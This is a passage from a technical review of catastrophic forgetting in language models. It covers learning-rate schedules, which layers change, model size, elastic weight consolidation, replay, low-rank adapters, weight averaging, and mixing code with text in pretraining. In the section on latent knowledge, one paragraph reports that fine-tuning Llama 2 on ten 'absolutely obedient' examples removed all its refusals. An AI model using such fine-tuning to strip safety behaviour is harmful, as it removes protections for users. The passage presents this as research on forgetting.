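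The distance between the training data and ordinary English does not fully explain the difference. Pi and colleagues trained BART on calculations that also contained no words, and it kept its language ability. The database queries used to train RoBERTa may be closer to English than they look, because the tables that came with them contain ordinary words.

### Learning rate and number of steps

Most models finish pre-training with a low learning rate. To help the model learn new data well, researchers usually raise the rate again, then lower it gradually, which they call re-warming and re-decaying. In the Pile experiments, a model that stayed at the low final rate forgot the least on both the English and German data, but it also learned German least well. Raising the rate to a higher peak increased both learning and forgetting, though doubling or halving the peak made only a small difference.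 A longer warm-up delayed the forgetting but did not reduce it.

The shape of the learning-rate schedule may also matter. *Beyond Cosine Decay* (2025) compares the usual schedule, in which the rate rises and then falls, with "infinite" schedules, which are designed to let training continue indefinitely. When training moved from web text to computer code, models with infinite schedules had a lower loss on the web text.

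Two studies from 2026 found that models trained with lower learning rates forget less even when they learn the new data equally well, so learning less does not explain the difference. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained small models on English, then on Spanish until all of them reached the same Spanish loss. The models with lower learning rates during Spanish training had forgotten less English. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found the same when they trained four one-billion-parameter models on chat data and tested them on six general tasks.

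Rofin and colleagues also explain why large steps are worse. They found that the model's representations rotated roughly in proportion to the length of each step, while the improvement in the new loss grew by less and less. A few large steps therefore disturb the model more than many small ones that achieve the same improvement. Most of the difference arose early in training.

Marek and colleagues found that below a certain learning rate, halving the rate doubled the number of steps needed without further reducing forgetting. This may be why Wang and colleagues' rule works using only the sum of the learning rates. At low rates, forgetting depends on that sum, while larger steps do additional damage.

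How a model was pre-trained also affects how much it forgets. Rofin and colleagues argue that lowering the learning rate at the end of pre-training leaves the model in a region where the loss has sharper curvature, so the same later training steps do more harm. Consistent with this, Marek and colleagues found less forgetting in models pre-trained at a high learning rate.

Neither arithmetic paper by Sharma and colleagues gives the learning rate used for the arithmetic training, so too high a rate may have caused the collapse. The number of training steps is a less likely cause, because the unprotected GenBERT trained for much longer.

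### Which layers change, and how large the model is

Damage to a model's lowest layers seems to be the hardest to repair. In *Is BERT a Cross-Disciplinary Knowledge Learner?*, Kao and Lee (2021) replaced BERT's word embeddings, the numbers that represent each token at the input, with random values. They left the other layers intact and fine-tuned the model on GLUE. Its average on eight tasks fell from 80.9 to 55.9, not far above the 53.2 they reported for a network with no pre-training.

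Changes to the top layers matter less because fine-tuning alters those layers anyway. Kovaleva and colleagues found that the last two of BERT's 12 layers changed most on every GLUE task they tested except QQP. This helps explain APOLLO's good scores, since its logic training changed only the top two of its 24 layers.

Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of the lower layers directly. In their experiment with invented biographies, final accuracy on the old questions was 11%. Keeping the bottom layers fixed during the second stage raised this to 44%, while the other methods they tried that didn't use stored old data reached at most 22%. Mixing in some of the old data also restored performance.

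The evidence on model size is less consistent. Marek and colleagues pre-trained models of different sizes until they had the same loss, then trained them all to the same loss on new data. The larger models forgot less, which the researchers attribute to spare capacity, citing estimates that a language model can store two to four bits per parameter. A model with six million parameters, trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, could not learn Spanish without losing English.

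Interference may also be weaker in larger models. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) mixed a rare task into ordinary language training and scored how similar the two gradients were on a selected set of neurons, with zero meaning unrelated. The score averaged 0.10 in a model with 20 million parameters and almost exactly zero in one with a billion. The smaller model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.09, however, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

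Wang and colleagues, however, found that the extra loss followed the same curve in models with 106 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The two results may be compatible, because Wang and colleagues gave every model the same training schedule, whereas Marek and colleagues stopped training each model once it had learned enough. A larger model may reach that point sooner.

Lack of capacity almost certainly did not cause BERT's collapse. Even if BERT had memorised the results of all 41,250 sums, at about 25 bits each, it would have needed only roughly a million bits. At two bits per parameter, it could store about 220 million bits.

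### When the knowledge is still there

Some models that appear to have forgotten an ability have only lost access to it. Zheng and colleagues took Llama 2, a chat model that refused every harmful request in their test, and trained it on ten examples that gave it a new identity as an absolutely obedient assistant. Its refusal rate dropped to zero. They then trained it on ten refusals, and the rate returned to about 99%. Ten examples could hardly have retaught the model everything it had learned in its original safety training.

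Palit and colleagues worked out how old facts can vanish and return. When a model learns a new fact, it adjusts its internal representation of that input and of every similar input. If the new inputs have a lot in common, and their answers all come from one part of the vocabulary, the adjustments mostly agree. The representations of old facts then drift in the same direction. In a simplified model, the speed of the drift is

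$$\dot{h}_{\text{old}} \approx -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}_{\text{new}}$$

where α measures how much the inputs have in common and $\bar{\delta}_{\text{new}}$ is the average error signal from the new facts.

The drift makes the model favour the new answers for every question, but the old facts keep their positions relative to one another. Normalisation, which rescales each representation to a fixed size, at first worsens the problem by shrinking the part that distinguishes one fact from another. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shared drift interferes with them too, and training reverses it. If the new answers come from the whole vocabulary instead, the adjustments largely cancel out and the model forgets only gradually.

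Palit and colleagues confirmed this in a small model trained on invented biographies. When they subtracted the average change in the output scores for old facts, the collapse disappeared, leaving only a slow decline caused by changes specific to each fact.

Palit and colleagues then trained OLMo 2, a language model with a billion parameters, on new facts about either invented people or real products. The old facts came back by themselves after training on invented people, whose employers and home towns can't be guessed from their names. They never came back after training on real products, apparently because the kind of product is a clue to its manufacturer, so the shared drift stays useful. But even then, most of the old facts returned when the researchers removed the single largest direction of change from each weight matrix. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. A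 score that stays low throughout training therefore doesn't prove that the facts were erased. The researchers tested only one pre-trained model, and the two sets of new facts also differed in other ways.

Training on bare arithmetic seems to meet the conditions for this kind of collapse. Every input is a sum with its result hidden, and every answer consists of digits, whereas the hidden words in APOLLO's training came from all over the vocabulary. A large shared drift would make BERT's representations of different sentences more alike, which could weaken the signal used in fine-tuning. This is conjecture, since Palit and colleagues studied factual recall in models that generate text. BART also did not collapse, even though its training on sums had much the same features.

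### Which observations would separate lost access from erasure?

Zheng and colleagues briefly retrained a model on some of the old material and tested it on the rest. Palit and colleagues undid part of the parameter change without any retraining. Both found that most of the facts the model had seemed to lose were still there. Neither study tested grammar or used GLUE, and none of the experiments on arithmetic, logic or programs used either method.

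A third possible explanation for a low GLUE score is that fine-tuning failed. Kao and Lee's results help to tell the three explanations apart. They replaced every token in GLUE with another one, using the same substitutions throughout, and fine-tuned several models on the scrambled text. Scrambling makes no difference to a network with no pre-training, so the scores of such a network show what complete erasure would look like.

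| Task | No pre-training | BERT on scrambled GLUE | BERT after arithmetic, normal GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8 |
| SST-2 | 81.0 | 79.6 | 88.1 |
| STS-B | 8.3 | 77.8 | 80 |
| MNLI, matched | 61.4 | 68.6 | 32.7 |

The arithmetic-trained BERT's score of 80 on STS-B is poor evidence that it retained word meanings. An ordinary BERT scored nearly as well with every word scrambled, presumably because it could still compare two sequences of tokens. The SST-2 score is better evidence, since it is seven points higher than that of the network with no pre-training.

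The MNLI score is again far too low for erasure alone to explain. Kao and Lee also found evidence that fine-tuning can fail on this task despite its many training examples. The larger BERT averaged 44.5% on scrambled MNLI, with a standard deviation of 21.2 points over three seeds. Two runs at about 32% and one at about 69% would give roughly those figures, so two of the three runs had probably learned nothing.

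Two experiments on the arithmetic-trained BERT, each needing little compute, would largely settle the question. Researchers could give it a short period of ordinary masked-word training before fine-tuning, and give a randomly initialised BERT the same amount. If the CoLA score returned to nearly 59 in the first model and stayed near zero in the second, the knowledge of grammar must have survived. They could also remove the largest direction of change from each weight matrix, as Palit and colleagues did, and then fine-tune on CoLA and MNLI. A recovery without extra masked-word training would show that the original knowledge was still in place.

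## What prevents the loss, and at what price?

Sharma and colleagues prevented most of the GLUE losses from arithmetic training by penalising changes to important parameters, and their models learned arithmetic at least as well with the penalty as without it. For large models, the best evidence is for replay, which mixes some data like the original training data into the new training. In one experiment, replacing 1% of the new text with old text halved the damage. Low-rank adapters and weight averaging need no old data, but they have worked less consistently.

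### How elastic weight consolidation works

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

Here θᵢ\* is the value of a parameter before the new training, *F*ᵢ is its Fisher information on the old data, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) compares the penalty to a spring that ties each parameter to its old value and is stiffer for parameters that matter more to the old task.

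They derive it from Bayes' rule. Given old data *A* and new data *B*, the best parameters are the ones that maximise

$$\log p(\theta \mid A, B) = \log p(B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid A) - \log p(B)$$

The first term is the new loss with its sign reversed, and the last does not depend on the parameters. All the information about the old data is therefore in the middle term, which gives the probability of each setting of the parameters after training on *A*. Nobody can calculate that distribution exactly for a large network. Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate it with a bell curve centred on the old values, narrower for parameters with higher Fisher information. The logarithm of a bell curve is a quadratic, which becomes the penalty. The approximation is most accurate close to the old values.

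A model with one parameter shows the trade-off. Suppose the old value is 0, the new loss is ½(θ − 1)², and the old loss rises by ½*F*θ². The new task alone would move the parameter to 1. With the penalty, the total loss is lowest at

$$\theta = \frac{1}{1 + \lambda F}$$

The table shows the result for *F* = 4.

| λ | Final θ | Rise in old loss | Remaining new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 0 |
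| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.48 |

Stopping halfway avoids three-quarters of the damage to the old task and gives up only a quarter of the improvement on the new one. A very large λ prevents nearly all learning. But a parameter that hardly matters to the old task, with *F* = 0.04, still moves to 0.96 when λ is 1. EWC relies on a large network having enough such parameters to learn the new task.

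Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels in a different fixed order for each task. A network with no penalty forgot the first task. Penalising changes to every parameter equally protected the first task better, but the network could not learn the second properly. With EWC, the network learned the second task well and still performed well on the first.

### Arithmetic without the collapse

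Sharma and colleagues (2022) added EWC to DistilBERT's arithmetic training. They tried values of λ from 10⁻⁴ down to 5 × 10⁻¹¹ and chose 10⁻⁸, the largest at which the model began to learn arithmetic. Smaller values made arithmetic easier to learn but offered less protection.

| Measure | Original | Arithmetic, no penalty | Arithmetic with EWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error on sums | 34 | 1.56 | 1.55 |
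| CoLA | 48.3 | 0.0 | 41.9 |
| MNLI | 80.7 | 35.5 | 79.5 |
| MRPC, mean of accuracy and F1 | 88.0 | 75.2 | 85.7 |
| SST-2 | 89.7 | 87.6 | 89.6 |
| STS-B | 87.4 | 40.0 | 86.3 |

EWC prevented about 87% of the loss on CoLA and 97% of the loss on MNLI, with no increase in arithmetic error. All five language scores are still below their original values, so the arithmetic training probably did a little harm. The remaining gap on MNLI is 1.2 points, or about 120 sentence pairs.

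Because the EWC penalty applied throughout the arithmetic training, this model never collapsed, so the experiment doesn't show whether EWC could repair a model that had. It also doesn't show whether the unprotected model had lost its knowledge or merely failed to fine-tune, because staying close to the original parameters would prevent both.

Simpler remedies, such as a lower learning rate or fewer than 50 passes through the sums, might also have avoided much of the damage. The protected model was penalised for changing important parameters and still learned arithmetic just as well as the unprotected one, so the unprotected model probably changed more than it needed to. Sharma and colleagues did not test these remedies or an equal penalty on every parameter, so their results give little evidence of how much the Fisher information contributed.

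### Skill-LM

The 2023 paper by Sharma and colleagues applies EWC to the smaller BERT. Their model, Skill-LM, also has a regression loss, which grows with the numerical distance between the model's answer and the right one. Ordinary training treats a wrong digit as a wrong word, so an answer off by one can count as badly as one off by thousands. (The paper's formula subtracts the squares of the two numbers instead of squaring their difference, which must be a slip.) The regression loss has a small weight because the model's guesses can be wildly wrong early in training.

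Skill-LM trained on 41,250 sums, a quarter as many as GenBERT. Its training included no English text, though Sharma and colleagues needed some Wikipedia text to estimate the Fisher information. The table shows the share of sums each model got exactly right.

| Model | Sums in training | Familiar range | Next range up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenBERT | 165,000 | 100% | 1.32% |
| BERT, no regression loss or EWC | 41,250 | 96.63% | 7.20% |
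| Skill-LM without EWC | 41,250 | 95.67% | 9.66% |
| Skill-LM | 41,250 | 98.01% | 19.44% |

EWC doubled accuracy on the unfamiliar range, from 9.66% to 19.44%, and raised it on the familiar range, so retaining English did not make the model worse at arithmetic here. Sharma and colleagues suggest that EWC's penalty stopped the model from fitting its training sums too closely. They credit the regression loss with a significant improvement on unfamiliar numbers, but it added only 2.5 percentage points, against almost ten from EWC. No model got more than 0.12% right on even larger numbers, so none had learned a general method of addition.

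Sharma and colleagues report that Skill-LM outperforms GenBERT on eight of the nine GLUE tasks. Where the metric allows it, the last column of the table below gives the gap as a number of development examples.

| Task | BERT | GenBERT | Skill-LM | Skill-LM's lead over GenBERT, in examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 59 | 54 | 58 | – |
| STS-B | 89 | 88 | 89 | – |
| MNLI, matched | 83.85 | 83.00 | 84.07 | 105 of 9,815 |
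| MRPC, accuracy | 86.76 | 85.04 | 86.88 | 7.5 of 408 |
| QNLI | 90.55 | 90.83 | 91.54 | 39 of 5,463 |
| QQP | 90.61 | 90.78 | 90.96 | 73 of 40,430 |
| RTE | 65.34 | 67.86 | 65.70 | −6 of 277 |
| SST-2 | 91.62 | 91.51 | 92.37 | 7.5 of 872 |
| WNLI | 56.33 | 55.63 | 56.18 | less than 1 of 71 |

The WNLI result should not count, because neither model does better than giving the same answer to every example. The reported average of 56.18% must also be wrong, since two runs on 71 examples can't produce it. If the models were equally good, one or the other would lead on at least seven of the remaining eight tasks about one time in 14 by chance.

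Each score is an average over only two seeds, and the variation between seeds is often as large as the lead. On CoLA, Skill-LM leads by 0.04, which is also the standard deviation between its own two runs. On MNLI, it leads by 1.1 points, but GenBERT's two runs differed by about 0.8. Its most convincing win is on QNLI, but there it beats ordinary BERT by a full point, more than its lead over GenBERT. Arithmetic training is unlikely to have improved BERT's English, so differences of this size probably come from fine-tuning.

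Skill-LM roughly matches both GenBERT and BERT on GLUE, which is impressive for a model that would otherwise have scored 33% on MNLI. The results don't show that EWC preserves English better than GenBERT's masked-word training, an early form of replay. GenBERT also learned a much wider range of skills, including handling dates and answering questions about passages.

### Choosing the strength of the penalty

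EWC has also worked on a larger model. In *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025) trained a two-billion-parameter Google model on Lithuanian web pages. Without a penalty, the model's scores fell sharply, including on school mathematics problems, which the web pages did not cover. With λ above about a million, it kept its mathematical ability, and at 10¹² it barely changed. At intermediate values, it retained its English and did better on five of seven Lithuanian benchmarks, so here too the penalty helped with the new material. But they did not compare EWC with any other method, and they estimated the Fisher information from MMLU, a set of exam questions that was also one of their seven tests.

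The useful values of λ were about 10⁻⁸ for DistilBERT and more than 10⁶ for Gemma2, so copying λ from another paper is unreliable. The values may differ partly because researchers calculate Fisher information in different ways. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared five methods on image tasks and found that the best λ could differ between them by orders of magnitude. On the harder task, a network without EWC averaged 69.5% accuracy. EWC raised this to 84.9% with the exact calculation and 83.4% with a common shortcut. The exact calculation on only 500 examples gave 84.6% and added 7% to the training time, so van de Ven recommends using fewer examples rather than a cruder formula.

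It may not even be necessary to calculate Fisher information separately, because common training algorithms already keep a running average of squared gradients, which is close to what Fisher information measures. In *Fishers for Free?* (2025), EWC worked slightly better with these stored values than with separately calculated ones, and both clearly beat an equal penalty on every parameter. However, people who download a finished model usually don't get the stored values. Finding λ takes more computation than calculating Fisher information. Šliogeris and colleagues tried six values, each taking about four hours on eight high-end processors.

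### How much old data does replay need?

Replay keeps the loss on old examples as part of the training objective. If the model starts to forget, that loss rises and its gradients counteract the change. This may be why a small share of old data is so effective.

The best measurements come from *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, the study that trained a 405-million-parameter model on the Pile and then on newer English or German text. The study replaced part of the new data with old data, so this replay did not lengthen training. The model's loss on the Pile was 2.17 before the new training.

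| Share of old data | Old loss after new English | New English loss | Old loss after German | German loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.44 | 2.50 | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.26 | 2.50 | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| 5% | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 2.21 | 2.51 | 2.46 | 1.13 |
| 50% | 2.16 | 2.54 | 2.24 | 1.22 |
| Retrained from scratch on both | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.26 | 1.25 |

Mixing 1% old data into the new training prevented two-thirds of the forgetting with English and about half with German, with almost no effect on the loss on the new data. The next few per cent helped much less. With German, 25% replay was needed to bring the loss on the old data down to 2.33, and at that level the German loss had risen to 1.16. Even with 50% replay, the model did slightly better on both languages than one retrained from scratch on all the data, which needed far more computing.

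In their main comparisons, the researchers used 5% replay for the milder change of data and 25% for the larger one. They recommend briefly testing several ratios, since the differences appear early in training. They also cite DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, which used 30% replay while training a model on six trillion further tokens to improve its coding, and the model kept most of its ability to write ordinary language. Arithmetic training might need a larger share of replay, because bare sums are further from English than German web pages are, but nobody has measured how different ratios affect GLUE scores.

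### Which examples to replay

The choice of old examples matters as well as the number. In *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026), 10% replay preserved a substantial amount of old factual knowledge. At the same ratio, replaying examples that covered a wider range of facts led to noticeably less forgetting. Sampling many Wikipedia articles would therefore work better than repeating a few.

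Two newer methods choose examples during training. *When to Review* (2026) adapts the spaced repetition that people use with flashcards, on the grounds that random replay wastes effort on examples the model still remembers. *Replay on Demand* (2026) replaces the fixed ratio of old to new examples with selection based on how much the model could still improve on each one, so the share of old data rises as forgetting appears. This method matched or beat fixed ratios across several domains and model sizes. Scoring the examples takes extra computation, but a smaller model can do it, and the resulting schedule can be used to train a model almost nine times as large.

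A language model can generate its own replay data. Marek and colleagues trained a tiny model on four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and adding modulo 1,000. Without replay, the model lost each task as it learned the next. When it also trained on examples generated by a frozen copy of itself, it lost none of them.

For larger models, they compared ordinary training on the replayed text with a penalty on changes to the model's predictions. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old model's probabilities for the next token and the new model's:

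$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_x p_{\text{old}}(x)\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}(x)}{p_{\text{new}}(x)}$$

It is zero when the two models make the same predictions. EWC instead limits changes to the parameters, whether or not those changes affect the model's predictions.

The KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting when Marek and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. It worked equally well on text that Llama had generated and on the training data of a different model, OLMo 3. Ordinary next-token training on the OLMo data caused more forgetting than no replay at all, perhaps because Llama then had to learn a second unfamiliar collection. The replayed text therefore need not come from the model's original training data, as long as the aim is to preserve the model's old predictions. The same method could work for BERT, with any broad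 collection of English text and a frozen copy of the model, but these experiments used only models that generate text.

Replay also let Marek and colleagues shorten training by using a high learning rate without the usual forgetting. It could not help their heavily trained six-million-parameter model, which lacked the capacity for Spanish alongside English.

### Low-rank adapters and frozen layers

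Another approach is to restrict what training can change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original weight matrix *W* and learns only an addition to it:

$$W' = W + \gamma AB$$

*A* is a tall, narrow matrix, *B* is a short, wide one, and γ is a scaling factor. The dimension that *A* and *B* share is the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

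Early tests, including fine-tuning RoBERTa on GLUE, suggested that LoRA performs as well as full training. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, considered tasks such as MNLI too easy for modern models and tested LoRA on code and mathematics instead. They trained the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 on up to 20 billion tokens. To measure forgetting, they averaged its scores on three tests of common sense and school science. The table shows results for continued pre-training with a rank of 256, which is high for LoRA.

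| Training data | New skill, full training | New skill, LoRA | Old abilities, full training | Old abilities, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 26.3% | 22.4% | 54.5% | 61.7% |
| Mathematical web pages | 29.3% | 20.3% | 61.3% | 61.6% |

After training on code, the model with LoRA scored about four points lower on programming than the fully trained model, but seven points higher on general ability. It needed all 20 billion tokens to reach roughly the programming score that full training reached with four billion, but it had forgotten less by then. After training on mathematics, it scored nine points lower on mathematics and kept almost no additional general ability. The mathematical web pages are mostly English prose, so full training on them did little damage to general ability.

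LoRA did better on smaller sets of questions and answers, where a rank of 256 matched full training on code with less forgetting. Biderman and colleagues therefore recommend LoRA for that kind of fine-tuning but not for continued pre-training. With a lower rank, the model learns less and forgets less.

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgot less than full training even when both had learned the new task equally well, so learning less doesn't seem to be the only reason it forgets less. At high learning rates, however, LoRA forgot more. Marek and colleagues also found that LoRA learned less and forgot more when they trained a 205-million-parameter model on mathematical text. They used the same low learning rate for every method, whereas Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA needs a rate about ten times higher than full training does. The low rate could explain why LoRA learned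 less, but not why it forgot more.

In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), the model again lost much of its earlier ability when trained with plain LoRA. Applying a penalty similar to EWC to the adapter reduced this loss by about four percentage points. Stronger penalties reduced it further but slowed the new learning.

Freezing whole layers is simpler still. It limited forgetting in Zheng and colleagues' biography experiment and did not reduce APOLLO's reasoning performance. It may work less well for arithmetic, because learning to read numbers digit by digit, as GenBERT did, probably requires changes near the input.

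### Averaging the old and new models

The cheapest method of all is to average the parameters of the models from before and after training:

$$\theta = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{old}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

In the one-parameter example above, an equal mix of the two models gives 0.5, the same compromise as EWC with λ = 0.25. In a real network, a mix of two models that perform well may not perform well itself, especially if the two are far apart.

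*Model Merging* (2026) describes averaging as a common way to recover general skills after aggressive fine-tuning, but one studied less systematically than other uses of merging. For example, averaging restored instruction-following in a model specialised in animal sounds. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, had less success with three models that other developers had trained heavily on code or reasoning. Adding even a little of the original model to Qwen2.5-Coder made it worse, and the reasoning model OpenThinker3 deteriorated badly. An earlier OpenThinker improved slightly overall but still lost some of its earlier knowledge. Harmon and colleagues suspect that the parameters had moved too far for averaging to work.

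Averaging during training keeps the models from drifting so far apart. In *Forget About It*, Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues (2025) pull the model part of the way back to its old parameters several times and continue training after each pull. They trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems and then on law. With a strong pull, its mathematics score ended only 0.4 points below where it had started, while its law score rose by 46 points. Between two of the settings they tried, weakening the pull raised the law score by about three points and lowered the mathematics score by three. Averaging once at the end preserved mathematics equally well, but the law score was about two points lower.

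Each pull acts like a spring of equal stiffness on every parameter. This kind of penalty stopped Kirkpatrick and colleagues' digit network from learning, but it may work better here because a pre-trained language model needs to change less to learn a new task. Qwen3 did only slightly worse in both subjects without averaging when ordinary training used a well-chosen lower learning rate. But Llama 2 lost nearly all its mathematical ability in ordinary training on law and kept much more with averaging.

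Kleiman and colleagues also compared averaging with 10% replay on four text-classification tasks learned one after another. The mean score was 78.8% with replay and 78.4% with averaging, a difference within the variation between seeds. Using both gave 79.8% in about the same time as replay alone. With adapters on a 14-billion-parameter model, averaging did slightly better than replay, but replay-based methods could do better on smaller models. *ORBIT* (2026) pulls the model back towards the original whenever it has moved too far, instead of on a fixed schedule.

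None of these studies used GLUE to compare averaging with EWC or replay after arithmetic training. Averaging the arithmetic-trained BERT with the original would be an easy first test, since it needs no data or further training before the usual fine-tuning.

The table compares what each method requires. For scale, full training with a common algorithm already stores about four numbers in memory per parameter.

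| Method | Old data | Memory | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | A sample of old or similar text, used once | Two more numbers per parameter | One pass over the sample, then several trial runs to choose λ |
| Replay | Old text throughout, typically 1% to 30% of the training data | Almost no change | No increase if old text replaces new text |
| Replay with a KL penalty | Similar text, or text the model generates | A frozen copy of the model | Extra batches through both copies, plus any text generation |
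| Low-rank adapters | None | Much less than full training | Often slower per batch, and more data for the same skill |
| Frozen lower layers | None | Less than full training | Less than full training |
| Averaging after training | None | A stored copy of the old model | Almost none, apart from testing different mixes |
| Averaging during training | None | One more number per trained parameter | Almost none |

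## Does it matter if code or logic comes before or alongside ordinary text?

The models in the earlier experiments had learned English before they were trained on arithmetic, logic or code. A model trained on code or logic from the start has no earlier English ability to lose, but it can still end up worse at English because it must store everything it learns in a limited number of parameters. If the total amount of training is fixed, every token of code also replaces a token of text.

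In experiments with small models, replacing up to three-quarters of the training text with code did little harm to reasoning in English but greatly reduced factual knowledge. Training briefly on brackets or formal logic before any English usually helped slightly, though one such task did lasting damage.

### Learning from code alone

In *Which Programming Language and What Features at Pre-training Stage...*, Uchiyama, Kojima and colleagues (2024) trained 13 copies of the smallest GPT-2 from scratch. They trained ten on a single programming language each, such as Python, C or Haskell, and one each on Wikipedia and the web collections C4 and FineWeb. Training took three passes through about 200 million tokens per copy, which is very little even for a model with 124 million parameters.

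They then gave the models logic problems, with three solved examples in each prompt. In the harder set, FLD, a model reads some facts and a hypothesis and must answer "PROVED", "DISPROVED" or "UNKNOWN". Nine of the ten code models got between 29% and 35% right. The Wikipedia model got 14% right, and the other two text models got none right.

Guessing among three answers would also score about a third. The code models had mainly learned to give one of the permitted answers, while the FineWeb model repeated the instructions or invented an answer such as "CONTAIN". When Uchiyama and colleagues fine-tuned a Python model and a FineWeb model on 10,000 FLD problems, the order reversed, and the Python model scored 34% while the FineWeb model scored 50%. Fine-tuning teaches both models the answer format, so this is the fairer comparison of their logic.

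Even the code models' ability to follow the format depended on English. Removing comments from the Python files lowered the FLD score from 34% to 23%, and also replacing variable and function names with random strings lowered it to zero.

Uchiyama and colleagues also ran the 13 models on GLUE, without fine-tuning them. Code and text models scored about the same on MNLI, QNLI and RTE. On the two paraphrase tasks, MRPC and QQP, the Wikipedia model had poor F1 scores, and the C4, FineWeb and Haskell models did much better. The researchers suggest that even a little code in web text helps a model compare meanings.

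A bias toward one answer would explain the pattern equally well. A model that labels every pair a paraphrase gets an F1 of 81 on MRPC and 54 on QQP, and a model that labels none a paraphrase gets zero on both. The similar scores on the inference tasks may only mean that none of these tiny models could do them. The paper plots the GLUE scores without listing them, and each model had a single seed. It is the most direct GLUE comparison of code and text, but it provides very little evidence about how much English a model can learn from code.

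### How much of the text can code replace?

Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, trained six 470-million-parameter models on 200 billion tokens each, varying only the share of code. They tested reasoning in English with tasks such as answering questions, completing stories and working out what a pronoun refers to, and world knowledge with two sets of factual questions. The table shows the change in score compared with a model trained only on text.

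| Share of code | Reasoning in English | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | +3.4% | −3.4% |
| 75% | No clear loss | −31% |
| 100% | −18.3% | −86% |

With 75% code, a model trains on 50 billion tokens of text instead of 200 billion. That seems to be enough to learn how English works, but the model can't learn facts that are missing from its training data.

Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, tried to distinguish losses caused by training on less text from losses caused by training on more kinds of material. In one series of models, the total stayed at 132 billion tokens while code replaced up to 90% of the text. In a second series, every model trained on the same 132 billion tokens of text plus up to 132 billion tokens of code, so a loss there can't come from training on less text. The models had 374 million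 parameters, with five seeds per mixture.

Code helped with multi-digit arithmetic and with translating sentences into logical notation. On a hard version of the translation task, the fitted line rises 15 points from no code to all code in the first series and 17 in the second. Arithmetic scores in the first series peaked at 40% to 50% code and then tended to fall, perhaps because the models were trained on too little English to process the questions correctly.

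The largest reported loss was on turning active sentences into passive ones. After fine-tuning on this task, accuracy in the first series fell from about 89% with no code to 52% with 90% code, according to the fitted line. In the second series, models trained on equal amounts of code and text reached about 64%, compared with 82% for models trained on the same amount of text and no code. Scores in the second series also fell by about five points on general-knowledge questions, such as how many legs a horse has. Both losses suggest that code can compete with English for model capacity, not only for training time.

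The scores vary a great deal, though. Petty and colleagues report R², the share of variation that a fitted line explains, and give a value of 1.000 for a line with a slope of zero. Their values are highest where the lines are flattest, so they almost certainly show the share left unexplained. If so, the amount of code explains only about 3% of the variation in the passive-sentence scores in the second series, and 28% in the first.

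They also found several of the losing tasks by searching BigBench, a collection of 204 language-model tasks, for scores that fell as code increased. With that many tasks, some scores would fall by chance. On the multiple-choice tasks in the first series, the average effect of code was statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the effects varied more than chance would explain. Code therefore does seem to change what a model is good at, even if some of the individual losses are noise.

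### Code first or mixed in

Aryabumi and colleagues also compared different orders of code and text. They trained one model on text alone, one on an equal mixture of code and text throughout, one on the equal mixture and then mostly text, and one on code and then mostly text. The later text stage still contained 10% code, a form of replay. All four models then had a final cooldown stage on 40 billion tokens of high-quality text, mathematics, instructions and code.

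| Recipe | Text / code, billions of tokens | Reasoning | Knowledge | Programming | Reasoning after cooldown | Knowledge after cooldown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 400 / 0 | 49.0 | 9.5 | 0.4 | 54.1 | 11.1 |
| Equal mixture | 200 / 200 | 51.8 | 8.1 | 9.0 | 53.2 | 11.1 |
| Equal mixture, then text | 280 / 120 | 53.0 | 9.9 | 4.8 | 54.9 | 10.9 |
| Code, then text | 180 / 220 | 53.3 | 9.5 | 4.1 | 52.1 | 10.3 |

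The second and fourth models saw similar amounts of text and code, so comparing them comes closest to testing the effect of order alone. Before cooldown, the model that began with code scored 1.5 points higher on reasoning and 1.4 points higher on knowledge than the equal mixture. But it solved only 4.1% of the programming problems, compared with 9.0% for the equal mixture. It had solved 15.5% at the end of its code stage, so it lost most of its programming ability while learning English.

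The advantage in English did not last through cooldown, the final stage of training. Before cooldown, every model with code in its training beat the text-only model at reasoning, by up to 4.3 points. Afterwards the largest lead was 0.8 points, and the model that began with code had dropped to last place. The widely quoted 8.2% gain in reasoning comes from comparing models before cooldown.

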